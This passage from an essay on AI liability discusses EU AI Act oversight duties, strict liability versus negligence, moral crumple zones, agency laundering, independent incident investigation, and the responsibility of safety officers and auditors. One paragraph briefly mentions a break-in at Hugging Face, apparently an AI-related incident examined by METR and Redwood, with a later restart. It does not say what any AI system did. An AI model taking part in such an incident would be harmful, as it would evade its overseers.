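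The clerk's working conditions seem to violate both articles. If the software cannot show her the payroll record, the provider has probably breached Article 14. If she has no authority to reject a recommendation, the agency has breached Article 26. If she has authority but only thirty seconds per case, the breach is less certain because Article 26 mentions support but not time, though a sensible court would treat time as part of support.

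The Act's penalties for these breaches fall on organisations and can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, though each member state decides how far to fine its public bodies. But the Act does not give the clerk the kind of immunity the British driver has. To comply with Article 26, the agency will probably keep a document naming her as the overseer and a certificate showing that she attended a course on automation bias. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, and these may show that she clicked "approve". After a wrong decision, the agency can use these records to argue that it met its obligations and that she was at fault.

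A training certificate is especially unfair evidence against an overseer, because automation bias can persist after training. A legislature could reduce the problem by protecting overseers from liability unless the deployer shows that the overseer had enough information, time and authority. A court could still blame an overseer who had all three and did not bother to check.

The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

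The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault had led to harm from an AI system, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued about whether to revive it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that Europe already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. But fines under that Act are paid to the state, so they do not replace the income of the man whose benefits stopped.

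The Product Liability Directive covers products only once a company has put them on the market or into service, so it may not cover a model that harms a stranger during testing. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a new law to cover AI testing and development as well. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, cites recent incidents with AI agents as a reason this question has become more urgent.

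### When reasonable care is not enough

Some AI systems will hurt people even if every company follows the rules on testing and oversight. Strict liability requires the company to pay for that harm, while negligence law leaves victims to bear their own losses if the company was careful.

Suppose a company makes robots that help elderly people at home. Without testing, the robots would cause €500,000 in injuries a year. Tests that cost €100,000 a year would reduce this to €200,000. Further tests would cost another €300,000 but prevent only €50,000 in injuries, so reasonable care probably does not require them. After paying for the first set of tests, the company earns €150,000 a year.

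| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings after testing | €150,000 | €150,000 |
| Compensation the company pays | €0 | €200,000 |
| Losses left with the injured | €200,000 | €0 |
| Company's result | €150,000 profit | €50,000 loss |

The company would run the first set of tests and skip the second under either rule, but the choice of rule affects whether it sells the robots at all. The economist Steven Shavell argued more generally in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a negligence rule affects how carefully a company acts, but not how much of a risky activity it undertakes.

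Strict liability can also stop a company from selling something useful. If the robots save families another €100,000 a year that the company cannot charge for, they do €250,000 worth of good and €200,000 worth of harm, but the company would still lose money and withdraw them. This is a serious objection to strict liability for products such as medical AI, where patients get much of the benefit. But a government that wants to keep such a product on the market could subsidise it, which would be fairer than leaving the people it injures to bear the losses.

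The best objection to negligence law is that it leaves the loss with a victim who could not control the risk and may not have benefited from it. The victim also has to prove what a careful company would have done, although most of the evidence is inside the company and a new technology may have no settled standard of care. The analysis of AB 316 for California's Senate defends negligence law because it motivates companies to test their products, but that motive disappears once a company has done what a court would consider reasonable.

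A negligence rule also leads people to look for someone who made a mistake. If the company was careful, or its carelessness is hard to prove, a distracted operator may be the easiest person to sue. Strict liability lets the victim recover money without blaming an operator, so it works better against moral crumple zones. It does less to prevent agency laundering, because a company can pay compensation without explaining why it sold the robot.

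### Independent investigations and better logs

Aviation separates accident investigation from decisions about liability. Under international rules, the purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Investigators do not work for the airline or the manufacturer, and witnesses have less reason to hide their mistakes from people who are not trying to punish them. Britain has adopted a similar approach for self-driving cars. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL]* included a chapter on how statutory inspectors investigate incidents.

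After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI decided which days METR and Redwood would examine. An independent body could have started with the first sightings in May and asked who approved the restart in July. Investigations by such a body would make agency laundering harder, because the institution would no longer control the questions.

Listing several causes would not necessarily protect operators from blame. The French investigators did so for the Air France crash, and CNN still led with the pilots. Investigators could make such headlines less likely by stating, for each cause, who could have removed it beforehand and at what cost. They would then have to discuss the speed sensors alongside the pilots' errors.

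Investigators also need records. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but the log may show only that the clerk approved a case at 10:42. To assign responsibility fairly, an investigator would need to know what was on her screen, who set the thirty-second target, who decided to match customers by name alone, and who had heard about earlier mistakes. Managers might avoid leaving such records by making awkward decisions only in conversation. Courts could discourage this by treating a missing record as evidence against the company, as the Product Liability Directive does when a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence.

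### Could a named officer or an auditor be blamed next?

Another way to deal with the problem of many hands is to name a responsible senior person in advance. British banks have had to do this since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of his or her responsibilities, which makes it hard to claim later that a matter was somebody else's job. If the bank breaks the rules in that manager's area, regulators can punish the manager, but only if they prove that he or she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

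An AI company could appoint a chief safety officer without giving her the powers to match the title. Suppose she signs off each release but cannot delay one, and sees a summary of the test results only after the company has announced the release date. By Sterz and colleagues' conditions, she lacks both causal power and epistemic access. If the model then causes harm, blaming her for the release would make her a moral crumple zone.

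She would still have more choice than the clerk. She could negotiate for a veto before taking the job, and could resign or object in writing if her colleagues ignored her. So it may be fair to blame her for putting her name to a process she knew was meaningless, but not for decisions that only the chief executive could make. If the chief executive can overrule her, the company should record each override, and responsibility for that release should pass to the chief executive.

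An outside auditor has even less control, because it cannot change the product and may see only what the company shows it. The auditor deserves blame if it ignores evidence of danger or claims more certainty than its tests support. If the company withheld relevant evidence or did not let the auditor test the part that failed, the company deserves most of the blame.

A company could also launder its agency through an auditor by choosing a friendly firm, limiting the questions and then announcing that independent experts had found the model safe. The department chair in Rubel and colleagues' example used her committee in the same way. A company would find this harder if a regulator appointed the auditor and the auditor could publish a list of what the company had refused to show it. The company should also have to give its own reasons for releasing the model, just as a judge in Wisconsin cannot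 rely on a COMPAS score alone.
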